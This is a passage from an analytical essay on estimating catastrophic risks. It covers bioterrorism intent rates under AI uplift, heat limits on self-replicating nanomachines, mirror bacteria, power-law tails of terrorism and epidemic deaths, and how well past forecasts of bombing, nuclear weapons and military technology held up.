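| Number of people with extreme beliefs, times the share who act on such beliefs | About 0.0005 | A minimum |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 0.3 | At least ten times too high |
| Survey, people without biology PhDs | 0.1 | A maximum |
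| Survey, biology PhDs | 10 | A maximum |

The two figures for presidential plots cannot both be right. The appendix divides 32 plots by an average of 175 million American adults over nearly eighty years and gets about one plot per 400 million adults per year, or 0.0025 per million. The main text uses 32 plots per 400 million, which is about thirty times as many, and rounds this to 0.1 per million.

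This could change the risk estimate a great deal. The table of six factors uses a rate of 0.03 per million for science graduates, the geometric midpoint of 0.01 and 0.1. With the appendix's figure for presidential plots, the midpoint would be 0.005. The appendix's own estimate is one person in a billion, or 0.001 per million, with an interval from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. If all the model's intent rates were thirty times lower, the risk would be about 0.006% a year today and 0.05% with AI.

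The higher rate, 0.03 per million, would mean 0.6 attempts a year among 20 million science graduates, or 18 in thirty years. That is about nine times the number Righetti found, but secrecy could account for the gap. The public record shows about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number was more than ten a year. If plots to cause an epidemic were equally well hidden, the higher rate would be plausible. Government agencies could check this against their own files, but outside researchers can't.

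Asking scientists directly doesn't help much either. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes discussions with people from over 30 Swiss research institutes, in which only one participant reported involvement in a case of suspected deliberate misuse. Most considered the risk very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. But if each institute had employed 200 scientists for twenty years, Righetti's intent rate for biology PhDs, 0.3 per million a year, would predict only 0.04 attempts in total. A survey of this size would probably find nothing even if the true rate were ten times higher.

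Attempts may also come in waves. Righetti cites the rise in jihadist attacks in Western countries from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. An average over thirty quiet years would poorly predict the number of attempts in the year after a widely publicised attack that others wanted to copy.

### Would easier attacks attract more attackers?

The model multiplies the number of capable people by an intent rate based largely on people who weren't capable, so it may miss people who would attack only if they had the means. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technical limits, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available.

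The record of failed and abandoned plots is consistent with that view, but also with the view that hardly anyone wants to carry out such an attack. People who already have the means to kill many others are a better test. Airline pilots can kill hundreds in minutes, and Righetti counts six murder-suicides by pilots between 1970 and 2024, about one per 3 million pilots per year. Pilots undergo medical checks and may differ from other people in other ways, but the low rate suggests that few people would commit mass killings just because they had an easy way to do it.

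The same comparison casts doubt on his rate for biology PhDs. He expects attempts to cause an epidemic to be at least ten times rarer than pilot murder-suicides, yet his figure of 0.3 per million equals the pilots' rate. The rate could reasonably be higher for biologists than for other graduates, because they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to think they would succeed. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher. But if the rate were 0.03 per million, today's risk would fall from 0.17% to about 0.06%, while the risk with AI would fall only from 1.4% to 1.2%. AI would then raise the risk about 18-fold instead of eightfold.

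People may be more likely to attack if they are able to succeed, so Righetti doubles the intent rate of people without biology PhDs when AI makes success more likely. Without that doubling, the risk of an epidemic in the AI scenario is 0.8% a year instead of 1.4%. If biologists' intent rate is high because they know they could succeed, other people might reach the same rate once AI made them capable, and the risk would be about 8.6% a year.

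There is also good reason to think that most newly capable people would not use the ability. Many attackers want publicity or the death of a particular person, and a gun or bomb is a much simpler way to get either. An epidemic could also kill the attacker's own supporters, which may be one reason al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, turned to the nerve gas sarin after failing to make biological weapons. COVID-19 showed what an epidemic could do but does not seem to have increased al-Qaeda's or Islamic State's interest in biological weapons. States have shown similar restraint, since far fewer have built nuclear weapons than President Kennedy feared in 1963.

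Newly capable people might also be less committed than those who could already succeed. Success now usually takes months of work, so the people most likely to manage it are those who care enough to keep going. AI would help people who might otherwise give up after a few weeks, and some of them might lose interest in the attack just as quickly. If the newly capable were only a tenth as likely to try as already capable people in the same group, the risk with AI would be about 0.24% a year, not much above today's 0.17%. AI could also make conventional attacks easier, so someone who became capable of both kinds of attack might still prefer a bomb.

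## Can the largest possible harm be bounded in advance?

Most of the extra deaths in Righetti's second AI scenario come from deadlier epidemics rather than additional attackers. A firm upper limit on the harm from one attack would help, because it would hold whatever the attacker's chance of success. Such limits exist, but most are too high to be very useful, and the lower ones usually depend on assumptions about what defenders will do.

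The largest possible harm can be far greater than a typical loss. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) collects death tolls for 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000, the mean was 4.9 million, and the largest, from the Black Death, was about 137.5 million. A hospital planning for an ordinary outbreak would use something like the median, but expected annual harm has to be calculated from the mean. The Black Death's toll is the largest so far, not an upper limit. It struck when the world had about 390 million people, and the same share of the 2020 population would be about 2.7 billion deaths.

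### Waste heat and self-replicating machines

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that microscopic machines able to copy themselves might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nobody has built such a machine, and some nanotechnology researchers doubt that anyone could. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast the machines could work.

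If each machine copied itself in 100 seconds and always had food within reach, the descendants of a single machine would use up the world's living matter in about two hours. Wind would take weeks to spread them around the world from one place, but an attacker could avoid that delay by releasing them in many places at once. The limit set by heat is harder to avoid, because rearranging molecules gives off heat, and if the machines worked too fast, the planet would warm until their food boiled or burned.

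The Earth loses heat to space faster as it gets hotter. At any given temperature, the machines can add only as much heat as the planet radiates beyond what it receives from the Sun:

shortest time for the last doubling = heat released in the last doubling ÷ (heat radiated at that temperature − heat from the Sun)

The last doubling matters most because it consumes about as much as all the earlier ones together. The table gives Freitas's times for that doubling, which depend on how much warming the machines cause and how much heat they release per kilogram built.

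| Warming | 100 megajoules per kg | 10 megajoules per kg | 0.1 megajoules per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 8 weeks | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Speed therefore makes the machines easier to detect. Freitas thought that climate scientists would notice 4°C of warming at once. If the machines used 100 megajoules per kilogram of biomass, they would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere while staying below that level. Much slower machines could escape thermal detection, but he estimated that regrowth could replace between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year. Machines that consumed less than regrowth replaced would not reduce the total.

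The conclusion depends heavily on the 100 megajoules, which is Drexler's estimate for designs that make no special effort to save energy. Drexler also claimed that 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory, which would cut 19 months to 14 hours. Freitas answered that nobody knows how to design such an efficient machine, and that living things, after very long evolution, still use about 38 megajoules for every kilogram of carbon they fix. This is a good reason to expect early machines to give off a lot of heat, but it is a judgement about engineering, and the laws of physics may still permit the 14 hours.

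The 20-month figure also requires more heat than the biosphere could supply. Freitas's table implies that the last doubling releases about 5 × 10²³ joules, but elsewhere in the paper he estimates that burning all the world's biomass would release only about 10²³ joules. Machines living on biomass alone could add no more heat than that, and with 4°C of warming they could release all of it in about four months. This check is possible because Freitas gave numbers. *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000) raises several concerns about the paper but thanks him for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often been about generalities.

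Some of Freitas's limits are much firmer. Natural radioactivity in deep rock supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while the machine designs he considered need at least 100,000 watts. No plausible gain in efficiency would close that gap, so he could reasonably dismiss machines that use this energy to eat down through the Earth's crust. At the surface, the heat argument limits only how fast the machines could work, so they could still eventually consume nearly all life unless somebody stopped them.

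### Mirror bacteria

Bacteria already grow and spread within physical limits, so those limits do little to bound the harm a new microbe could cause. An analyst has to identify what keeps existing microbes in check and judge whether the same things would restrain the new one.

Many biological molecules have a handedness. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala explained that a molecule with the wrong handedness doesn't fit its partners, just as her left glove doesn't fit her right hand. All known life builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would reverse both.

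Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, assessed what might happen if somebody created mirror bacteria. Some of the 38 authors had hoped to create them themselves, and most were at first sceptical that the risk was serious. The group concluded that it could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

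The argument has several steps, and the evidence is better for some than for others. The symmetry is well established, so a mirror bacterium alone in a dish would grow exactly as its natural twin does, given mirror-image nutrients or nutrients that have no handedness. Many common bacteria grow well on nutrients without handedness, which are found in many natural environments and inside animals. A mirror bacterium could therefore plausibly grow outside a laboratory, although it would have fewer usable nutrients than its competitors.

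The next step is that immune systems might fail to respond, because immune cells recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that prepares a protein for display to the immune system, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. But these experiments tested proteins, and a whole bacterium might provoke a response in some other way. Adamala and colleagues also acknowledge that scientists know less about the immune systems of plants and invertebrates.

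To cause an infection, mirror bacteria would also have to enter the body and multiply there. Ordinary bacteria regularly cross the skin, gut and lungs through small injuries, and a healthy immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria would probably get in by the same routes. The claim that they would then multiply fast enough to kill is inferred from what natural bacteria do when immunity fails.

In the environment, viruses that infect bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, because the viruses depend on molecules of the usual handedness. Adamala and colleagues are less definite about other predators and antibiotics made by rival microbes, saying that mirror bacteria "may" resist them. An organism that escaped most of these threats could persist and spread like an invasive species. According to McCarty and Moorhouse in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the accompanying technical report warned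 that such organisms could drive vulnerable species to extinction.

These barriers might all fail for the same reason, so treating them as independent would underestimate the risk. If three barriers each had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a thousand if they were independent, but one in ten if they always failed together from a single cause. Reversed handedness could be such a cause, though it might not defeat every barrier completely.

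None of this gives a death toll. Michael Kay, who co-wrote the assessment, said in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that there was not yet enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk. The assessment does weaken a common argument for a low ceiling, that no natural bacterium has ever caused comparable harm. Natural bacteria face predators and immune systems that evolved alongside them, so their record is poor evidence about an organism that might escape both.

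Further evidence could lower the upper bound on harm. If researchers found that human immune cells respond strongly to mirror molecules, the case that mirror bacteria could cause mass human infection would be much weaker, although crops might still be vulnerable. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying such interactions without building a mirror bacterium. They also invited others to challenge their analysis, and *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) lists meetings planned for 2025 in France, Manchester and Singapore to scrutinise it. Some of the group judged in a follow-up article, Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*, that the potential benefits of mirror bacteria did not outweigh the dangers.

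The 2024 assessment says that the ability to create mirror life is probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps prove difficult. Jack Szostak, another of the authors, told the magazine that it was probably "quite some ways off", but if only a few parts were hard, "who knows?" Nobody has attached a probability to the range, so it is not a 90% interval.

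### Power laws and large terrorist attacks

A record of past attacks can give the probability of a very large one, if the sizes follow a regular pattern. Often the pattern resembles a power law:

chance that an event is at least as large as x = (m/x)^α

Here m is the size at which the pattern begins, and α, the tail exponent, determines how quickly large events become rare. Events at least ten times as large are about 25 times as rare if α is 1.4, but only about four times as rare if α is 0.62. Human height does not follow this pattern, so no adult is ten times as tall as another.

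Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this approach to ask whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. From records of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, they removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people by their count, and fitted curves to the remaining attacks that killed at least ten. The largest of those killed about 500.

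The fitted power law has an α of about 1.4 (Clauset and Woodard report 2.4 because they describe the curve in a different form). Under this fit, each deadly attack has a probability of about 0.000027 of killing at least 2,749 people, so the probability of at least one attack that large among 13,274 is 1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274, or about 30%.

Two other curves fitted the data about as well. One of them, the log-normal, makes very large attacks rarer and gives an estimate of 11%. Estimating from the data where the power law begins raises the figure to 35%, so Clauset and Woodard report a range of 11% to 35%. These probabilities are for the whole period from 1968 to 2007, including 2001 itself, and are not a forecast made beforehand. A version using only data up to 1998 gave similar results.

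The uncertainty is wider than the headline range, because each estimate has its own 90% interval, and together these intervals run from 6% to 67%. The choice of reference class also matters, since modelling attacks separately by weapon type raises the central estimate to 56%. All these figures support the conclusion that an attack of that size was not a freak event, but they would be much less useful for setting an insurance premium.

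Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack on that scale between 2012 and 2021. They put it at 19% to 46% if the number of deadly attacks stayed at about 2,000 a year, and at 4% to 12% with 400 a year. The number of attacks affected the forecast more than the choice of curve did. They used three rough scenarios for the number of attacks because they thought predictions based on past trends or on expert views of particular conflicts might be too specific.

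*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objected to predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard replied in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) that the global pattern is surprisingly regular, which suggests that data on small attacks can help estimate the frequency of large ones. That is reasonable as long as attackers keep using similar methods. But the records consist mostly of bombings, shootings and similar attacks, so a curve fitted to them provides no information about a weapon that nobody has used.

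A power law fitted to the data gives attacks of every size some positive probability, including attacks that kill more people than exist, so any upper limit has to come from outside the data.

### When the average depends on the ceiling

For epidemics, the obvious upper limit is the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb had to use it because their data gave a tail exponent (α) of about 0.62, and a power law with no upper limit has an infinite average when α is 1 or less. In practice, the average of the observed death tolls tends to keep growing as the record gets longer, because sooner or later an epidemic kills more people than all the earlier ones combined.

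An infinite average death toll is absurd in a finite population. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, had proposed a way round this for quantities such as war deaths. They stretch the scale so that the upper limit moves to infinity, fit a power law to the stretched numbers, and then convert the result back. Apart from a small correction at the lower end, the stretching is

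z = −H × ln(1 − x/H)

where x is the number of deaths, H is the world's population and z is the stretched number. With H at 7.7 billion, the Black Death's 137.5 million becomes 138.7 million, so the historical data hardly change. But seven billion deaths becomes 18.5 billion, and the death of everyone becomes infinity.

For epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, Cirillo and Taleb calculated an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million from simply averaging the recorded tolls. They argue that the simple average underestimates the risk because the worst possible epidemics have not happened yet.

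The physicist Álvaro Corral disagreed with both the choice of curve and the stretching. His *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) found that a log-normal curve, which has a finite average, also fits the data well. His *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) showed that the stretching puts a surprising amount of probability on epidemics that kill almost everybody, with no physical reason. When he imposed a limit in other ways, he got averages from 2.7 million to 29.9 million. Some were well below the simple average of the recorded tolls, so it isn't clear that the simple average is too low.

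The simplest of Corral's alternatives uses an ordinary power law and cuts it off at the largest possible toll. If m is the smallest toll considered and h is the largest possible one, the average is

mean = [αm/(1 − α)] × [(h/m)^(1 − α) − 1] ÷ [1 − (m/h)^α]

The table applies this formula to epidemics that kill at least 200,000 people. The lowest limit is 200 million deaths, the highest estimate that Cirillo and Taleb list for the Black Death.

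| Largest possible toll | Mean if α = 0.5 | Mean if α = 0.62 | Mean if α = 0.8 | Mean if α = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 6.3 million | 4.2 million | 2.4 million | 0.66 million |
| 2 billion | 20 million | 10.5 million | 4.3 million | 0.68 million |
| 8 billion | 40 million | 18 million | 5.9 million | 0.69 million |

With α at 0.62, raising the limit from 200 million to 8 billion more than quadruples the average, even with the same data on past epidemics. With α at 1.4, as in the terrorism data, the limit makes almost no difference because huge events are rare. The choice of α matters just as much as the limit. Values of 0.5 and 0.8 are both within one standard error of Cirillo and Taleb's estimate, but with the limit at 8 billion they give averages that differ nearly sevenfold, more than the fourfold rise in deaths per epidemic that Righetti assumes in his second AI scenario.

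More records would help only slowly. With α at 0.62 and the limit at 8 billion, more than half of the average comes from epidemics that kill over a billion people. About one in 270 epidemics in the table's range would be that large. The record contains 25 epidemics in that range, and none killed a billion people. Corral estimates that a record of this length had about a 1% chance of including one that did. Starting the curve at 200,000 deaths, as Cirillo and Taleb do, makes the chance closer to 10%. Either way, the record would probably look much the same whichever limit was right.

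Corral concludes that calculating the average is pointless and that analysts should use other measures of risk. Expected annual harm requires an average, though, and an analyst who needs one can at least show how it changes with the exponent and the limit. The world's population may be too high a limit for natural epidemics because, as Corral points out, they don't usually reach everybody. That limit is still safer for an engineered organism or a mirror bacterium, since the records that might justify a lower one are of natural diseases.

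### Ceilings that assume a response

Defenders can keep the harm well below any physical limit, but that lower ceiling moves when their defenses change. Clauset and Woodard note that their estimates reflect past efforts to prevent attacks, because the data include only attacks that happened. If governments cut back those efforts, the largest attack on record would be a worse guide to what could follow.

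One of Freitas's variants shows most clearly why response time matters. Its machines float in the air, live on sunlight and carbon dioxide, and eventually cover the sky. He estimated that existing instruments would detect them at 1% of full coverage. They would reach full coverage about three and a half hours later. If defenders stopped the growth one hour after detection, the machines would cover about 4% of the sky, and after two hours about 14%. Better dust monitors might detect the machines much earlier, but defenders would have to install them beforehand.

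Freitas's proposed defences are as speculative as the machines they would counter. He calculated that defenders would need some 10²¹ microscopic robots to check every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later book, says that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. It also reports that the technology critic Bill Joy objected to relying on such defences. These defences can't justify a lower estimate of the largest possible harm until someone has built and tested them.

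Attackers can also adapt. Freitas considers machines that multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and attack. Once the attack begins, defenders lose most of the advantages he lists, and only the defenses they prepared in advance remain fully effective. A ceiling on harm based on early detection would therefore be too low for an attacker who knew how the detection worked.

Adamala and colleagues expect much less from defenders. They discuss antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror versions of the viruses that infect bacteria, but doubt that anyone could deploy these widely enough to stop mirror bacteria spreading through the world's ecosystems. A response may therefore reduce the maximum harm only slightly, although countermeasures could still protect some people and places.

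Analysts should therefore give two upper bounds on harm, one assuming no response and one assuming a stated response time. For Freitas's airborne machines, the first would be the whole sky and the second would be 4% of it, but only if defenders had a countermeasure ready to launch within the hour.

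## What do earlier technologies teach?

Historical analogy means estimating something about a new technology from the record of an older one. An analyst might use early air raids to estimate deaths from drone attacks, or the spread of nuclear weapons to estimate how many states will acquire some later weapon. Past forecasts can also show how large an analyst's errors are likely to be, provided someone wrote the forecasts down before the outcome was known. Without a written record, people tend to remember their predictions as better than they were.

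### Bombs on British cities

In 1937, British officials considering compensation for air-raid victims assumed that a German attack might last sixty days and kill 600,000 people. Bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the entire Second World War, according to *Arithmetic of Stress*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of wartime social policy. The officials had therefore overestimated the average harm from an attack at least tenfold.

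The officials assumed that each ton of bombs would kill or injure fifty people, so the 600,000 deaths and 1.2 million injuries they predicted would have required about 36,000 tons. Germany dropped about 71,000 tons over the whole war, roughly twice as much, and killed about a tenth as many people as the officials had predicted. In large cities, a ton caused 15 to 20 casualties during the main raids of 1940 and 1941, so their assumed rate was about three times too high even there. Many other bombs fell where fewer people lived, and casualty rates dropped steeply even a few miles from the centre of London.

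*The Expected Consequences*, an earlier chapter of the same history, traces the multiplier to sixteen night raids on London in 1917 and 1918. The Air Staff divided 1,088 casualties by an estimated 21 tons of bombs and rounded the answer down to fifty per ton. This was a very small sample. Of the 1,088 casualties, 123 came from a single hit on a London printing works and another 130 from Britain's own anti-aircraft shells. All the air raids on Britain in the First World War killed 1,413 people, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments still used the multiplier but no longer knew where it came from.

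The Spanish Civil War supplied newer data. The table shows how much the answer depended on which raids an official looked at.

| Raids | Casualties per ton |
|---|---|
| London, 1917–18, as the Air Staff calculated it | 52 |
| The same raids, with a later estimate of the tonnage | 45 |
| The same, leaving out anti-aircraft shells and a crush at a shelter | 38 |
| Barcelona, March 1938 only | 72 |
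| Barcelona, nearly the whole war | 17 |
| Large British cities, 1940–41 (the outcome) | 15 to 20 |

In late 1938 the department in charge of air-raid precautions raised its multiplier to 72, based on the March raids on Barcelona. About six months later it received figures for nearly the whole Spanish Civil War, which turned out to be an excellent guide to what happened in Britain. The files do not show whether all the planners who needed these figures saw them.

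The multiplier was only one cause of the error. Officials also overestimated the German bomber force and expected the attack to begin as soon as war broke out, but mass raids on London began a year later. Shelters and evacuation saved lives, so the forecast may have been wrong partly because it prompted a defence.

The same planners underestimated a different kind of harm. Bombing drove about 35 people out of their homes for every civilian it killed, and by June 1941 some 2.25 million people had lost their homes, at least temporarily. This surprised the authorities, who had issued a million burial forms before the war and listened to psychiatrists who expected three mental casualties for every physical one, but had thought much less about how to house people who were bombed out. A forecast that greatly overestimates deaths can still underestimate other harms.

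### The uranium needed for a bomb

In early 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists at the University of Birmingham, estimated that the critical mass of uranium-235, the smallest amount that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, was about 600 grams. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, so their estimate was almost 80 times too low.

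Critical mass affects the cost of attack, and underestimating it made attack look much cheaper than it was. Frisch and Peierls had overestimated how readily a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (Pearson, 2024) describes the value they used as a conjecture. The error was so large partly because a sphere's mass grows with the cube of its width. A 46-kilogram sphere is only about four times as wide as a 600-gram one, so an analyst who calculates a length and then cubes it can turn a moderate error into an enormous one.

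Frisch and Peierls were right that a bomb was feasible and would probably destroy the centre of a big city. These conclusions held because an aircraft could carry either the amount of uranium they estimated or the amount actually needed. They called the bomb "practically irresistible" and thought the only effective reply was to threaten retaliation with a similar one. They underestimated the explosion, suggesting the equivalent of 1,000 tons of dynamite, but the Hiroshima bomb released about fifteen times that.

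Whether an 80-fold error matters therefore depends on the question. The error made little difference to the British government in 1940, which needed to know whether to start a research programme, but it would have mattered a great deal to someone estimating the actor count. At an invented price of $1,000 a gram, 600 grams would cost $600,000, which many private groups could afford, while 46 kilograms would cost $46 million, which very few could.

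### How many nuclear states?

In *The President's News Conference* of March 1963, Kennedy (1963) said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also mentioned a possible 25 during the 1970s. These totals included the four existing powers, although Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reports them as new states. By the end of the 1970s, six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel, which had not announced a test, was widely believed to have weapons. Kennedy's figures for the mid to late 1970s were therefore two to four times too high.

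The parameter here is the actor count, and the main mistake was to assume that countries able to build a bomb would build one. Yusuf finds the same mistake in many forecasts of the period. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of technology and industry to list twelve countries that could produce weapons within five years. Only three of them (France, China and India) ever did. A month before the press conference, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a list of eight likely candidates. McNamara rated the motivation of most of them as low or unclear, but Kennedy left out those ratings when he spoke.

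A forecast from 1962 shows how much intent could add to predictions based on capability. The British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox listed ten countries that could build a bomb by 1971 at the latest, and noted each country's attitude separately. They described six as hostile to having their own weapons, uncertain, or interested only in sharing an ally's, and none of the six has built any. The other four either leaned towards nuclear weapons or were keeping the option open. China, India and Israel went ahead, and West Germany did not. Predicting that every capable country would build a bomb would have been right for three of the ten, while predicting it only for those four would have been right for three of the four. This is a large improvement, though the sample is small.

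Beaton then abandoned a method that was working because of one surprising case, China's nuclear test in 1964. In 1966 he suggested that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons between 1975 and 1985, and that there could be 32 potential nuclear states by 1995.

Forecasters also often predicted that weapons would arrive later than they did. Five days before the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, an American intelligence report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Estimates of the number of Soviet missiles were less accurate than estimates of the number of nuclear states. In 1957 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles deployed by mid-1961, but it had four.

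Kennedy's forecast was also conditional. He said that nuclear weapons would spread "unless we are successful" in negotiating a nuclear test ban, and a partial ban followed within months. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, judges that international efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have been relatively successful. So good policy may explain some of the gap between forecast and outcome. Events after 1963 can't explain all of it, because American intelligence had already reported in 1960 that several capable countries were not interested in nuclear weapons. But American promises to protect those countries probably contributed to their lack of interest, and a forecaster who assumed it was permanent would have been wrong if the promises had lapsed.

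### Machine guns and barbed wire

Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of machine guns and barbed wire is the hardest to score. The parameter was the cost ratio for taking ground, and most analysts before the First World War overestimated the attacker's advantage. Nobody can now say by how much, because the argument was mostly about tactics and there is no agreed numerical forecast to compare with the losses.

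In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, foreign observers watched infantry attack trenches protected by machine guns and wire. Japanese attacks often succeeded, with very heavy casualties, and many observers concluded that soldiers with enough determination would still break through. They should also have considered how many casualties each success took.

Unlike many of his contemporaries, the Warsaw banker Ivan Bloch predicted in the 1890s that modern firepower would drive armies into trenches and produce a long stalemate. He also predicted, much less successfully, that this would make a great war practically impossible for any government that understood it. Bloch is easy to identify after the event, but it would have been harder in 1913 to pick him out from all the other people with strong opinions about the next war.

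### Scoring many forecasts at once

Four famous cases cannot give an error rate, so it is better to grade a whole set of forecasts. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) graded 81 predictions made in the 1990s, nearly all about 2020. The sources included a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated how far each prediction had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rating was 0.76.

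That is a respectable score, but it measures technical readiness, and none of the scores tests a forecast of the offense-defense balance. A prediction counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had built the system and shown in tests that it worked, had put it on sale, or was using it even experimentally. The prediction that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy numerous ground targets could therefore count as entirely true without anyone knowing what it costs to shoot the drones down.

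The scoring was also generous. Kott and Perconti mention an earlier review in which only 14% of technology forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead succeeded. That review counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened close to the predicted date, within about seven and a half years either way for a 25-year forecast. Kott and Perconti gave full credit for anything that existed by 2020, even if it had appeared two decades earlier. The two percentages are therefore not comparable, and the difference between them reflects the scoring rules more than the forecasters' accuracy.

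Predictions about sensors, communications and computing scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour scored 0.65. Predictions about weapons that fire directly at a visible target scored lowest, at 0.50. Kott and Perconti note an earlier suggestion that computing was already following a steady trend, but they don't claim to know the reason for the difference. If the suggestion is right, a forecaster should be more confident about the computing inside a new weapon than about the weapon's physical effects.

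Kott and Perconti's study has two omissions that matter for anyone worried about catastrophic attacks. It left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it did not count technologies that nobody had predicted. A forecaster who predicted ten minor gadgets correctly and missed the atomic bomb would therefore have scored 1.0. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that this second omission is perhaps the most profound limitation of their study.

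One of their five sources was a 2000 book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, who later reviewed his forecasts for 29 types of military technology in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018). He had expected revolutionary change in two, high change in eight and moderate change in nineteen. Moderate meant improving by a few percent or at most a few tens of percent, high meant roughly 50% to 100%, and revolutionary meant that forces could do important things they previously could not even attempt.

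| Forecast in 2000 | Number | Same grade in 2018 | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | None |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 down to moderate, 1 up to revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 up to high |

Counting correct forecasts is a poor way to measure accuracy when a few forecasts matter far more than the rest. In a companion paper, O'Hanlon (2018) called his estimates "mostly correct", and 19 of the 29 grades stayed the same after revision. Rating every technology "moderate" would have matched 24 of the revised grades, but it would have missed the revolution in computers, which O'Hanlon got right and which mattered more than most of the others put together.

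He correctly predicted revolutionary progress in computers but missed its effect on the offense-defense balance. He admits that he did not adequately foresee how vulnerable to cyberattack computers would make the armed forces that relied on them, and he now thinks this may be the most consequential development of the period. He found it hardest to predict how several technologies would combine and how military organisations would respond. He had underrated robotics for the same reason, since drones benefited from many small improvements at once and from the demands of the wars that followed the attacks of September 2001.

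### Does the balance ever change much?

Some people draw a more general lesson from history: new technology rarely changes the offense-defense balance by much. Their main evidence is that deaths in war, as a share of the population, show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, and hackers have not taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has also fallen sharply without a visible increase in biological attacks. This may be because attackers have to defend themselves too. An invader must hold the land it conquers and a hacker must protect their own computers, so a technology that favours attack both helps and endangers them.

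Critics reply that the offense-defense balance has clearly changed many times. Castles favoured the defender until cannon could knock down their walls. Machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defender again, and tanks later helped the attacker.

The critics also object to using deaths as the measure. This seems to me the stronger point, because total deaths can stay the same while the parameters behind them change a great deal. Suppose a new weapon doubles an invader's chance of success, but frightened countries form alliances that halve the number of invasions. If each successful invasion kills as many people as before, expected deaths do not change. Machine guns could even have raised deaths while helping defenders, because generals kept ordering attacks.

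We can also learn very little about killings by individuals from the death rate in wars. Explosives and rapid-fire guns have greatly increased the number of people one person can kill, but such killings are too small a share of all violent deaths to visibly change a graph of war deaths. When attacks are rare, a period without any is weak evidence that the risk is low. By the 3/n rule, 25 years without an epidemic from an engineered virus would still be consistent with a chance of up to about 12% a year, which is far above Righetti's estimate even with much more capable AI.

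The flat trend is still a good reason to doubt claims that a new weapon will soon make wars between states far deadlier than any in the past. But it doesn't justify assuming that the cost ratio or the number of people able to attack will stay the same.

### Choosing the cases

Much of the disagreement arises because people count different cases. Few of the military inventions since 1400 transformed warfare, but nearly all of those that a history book treats as turning points did. O'Hanlon's list, which he drew up in advance, is a fairer sample than either. By his own assessment, 3 of its 29 technologies (about 10%) changed in a revolutionary way over two decades. That is a reasonable starting figure for revolutionary technical change in a broad type of military technology. The corresponding figure for the offense-defense balance is unknown, because nobody has assessed a comparable list for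 it.

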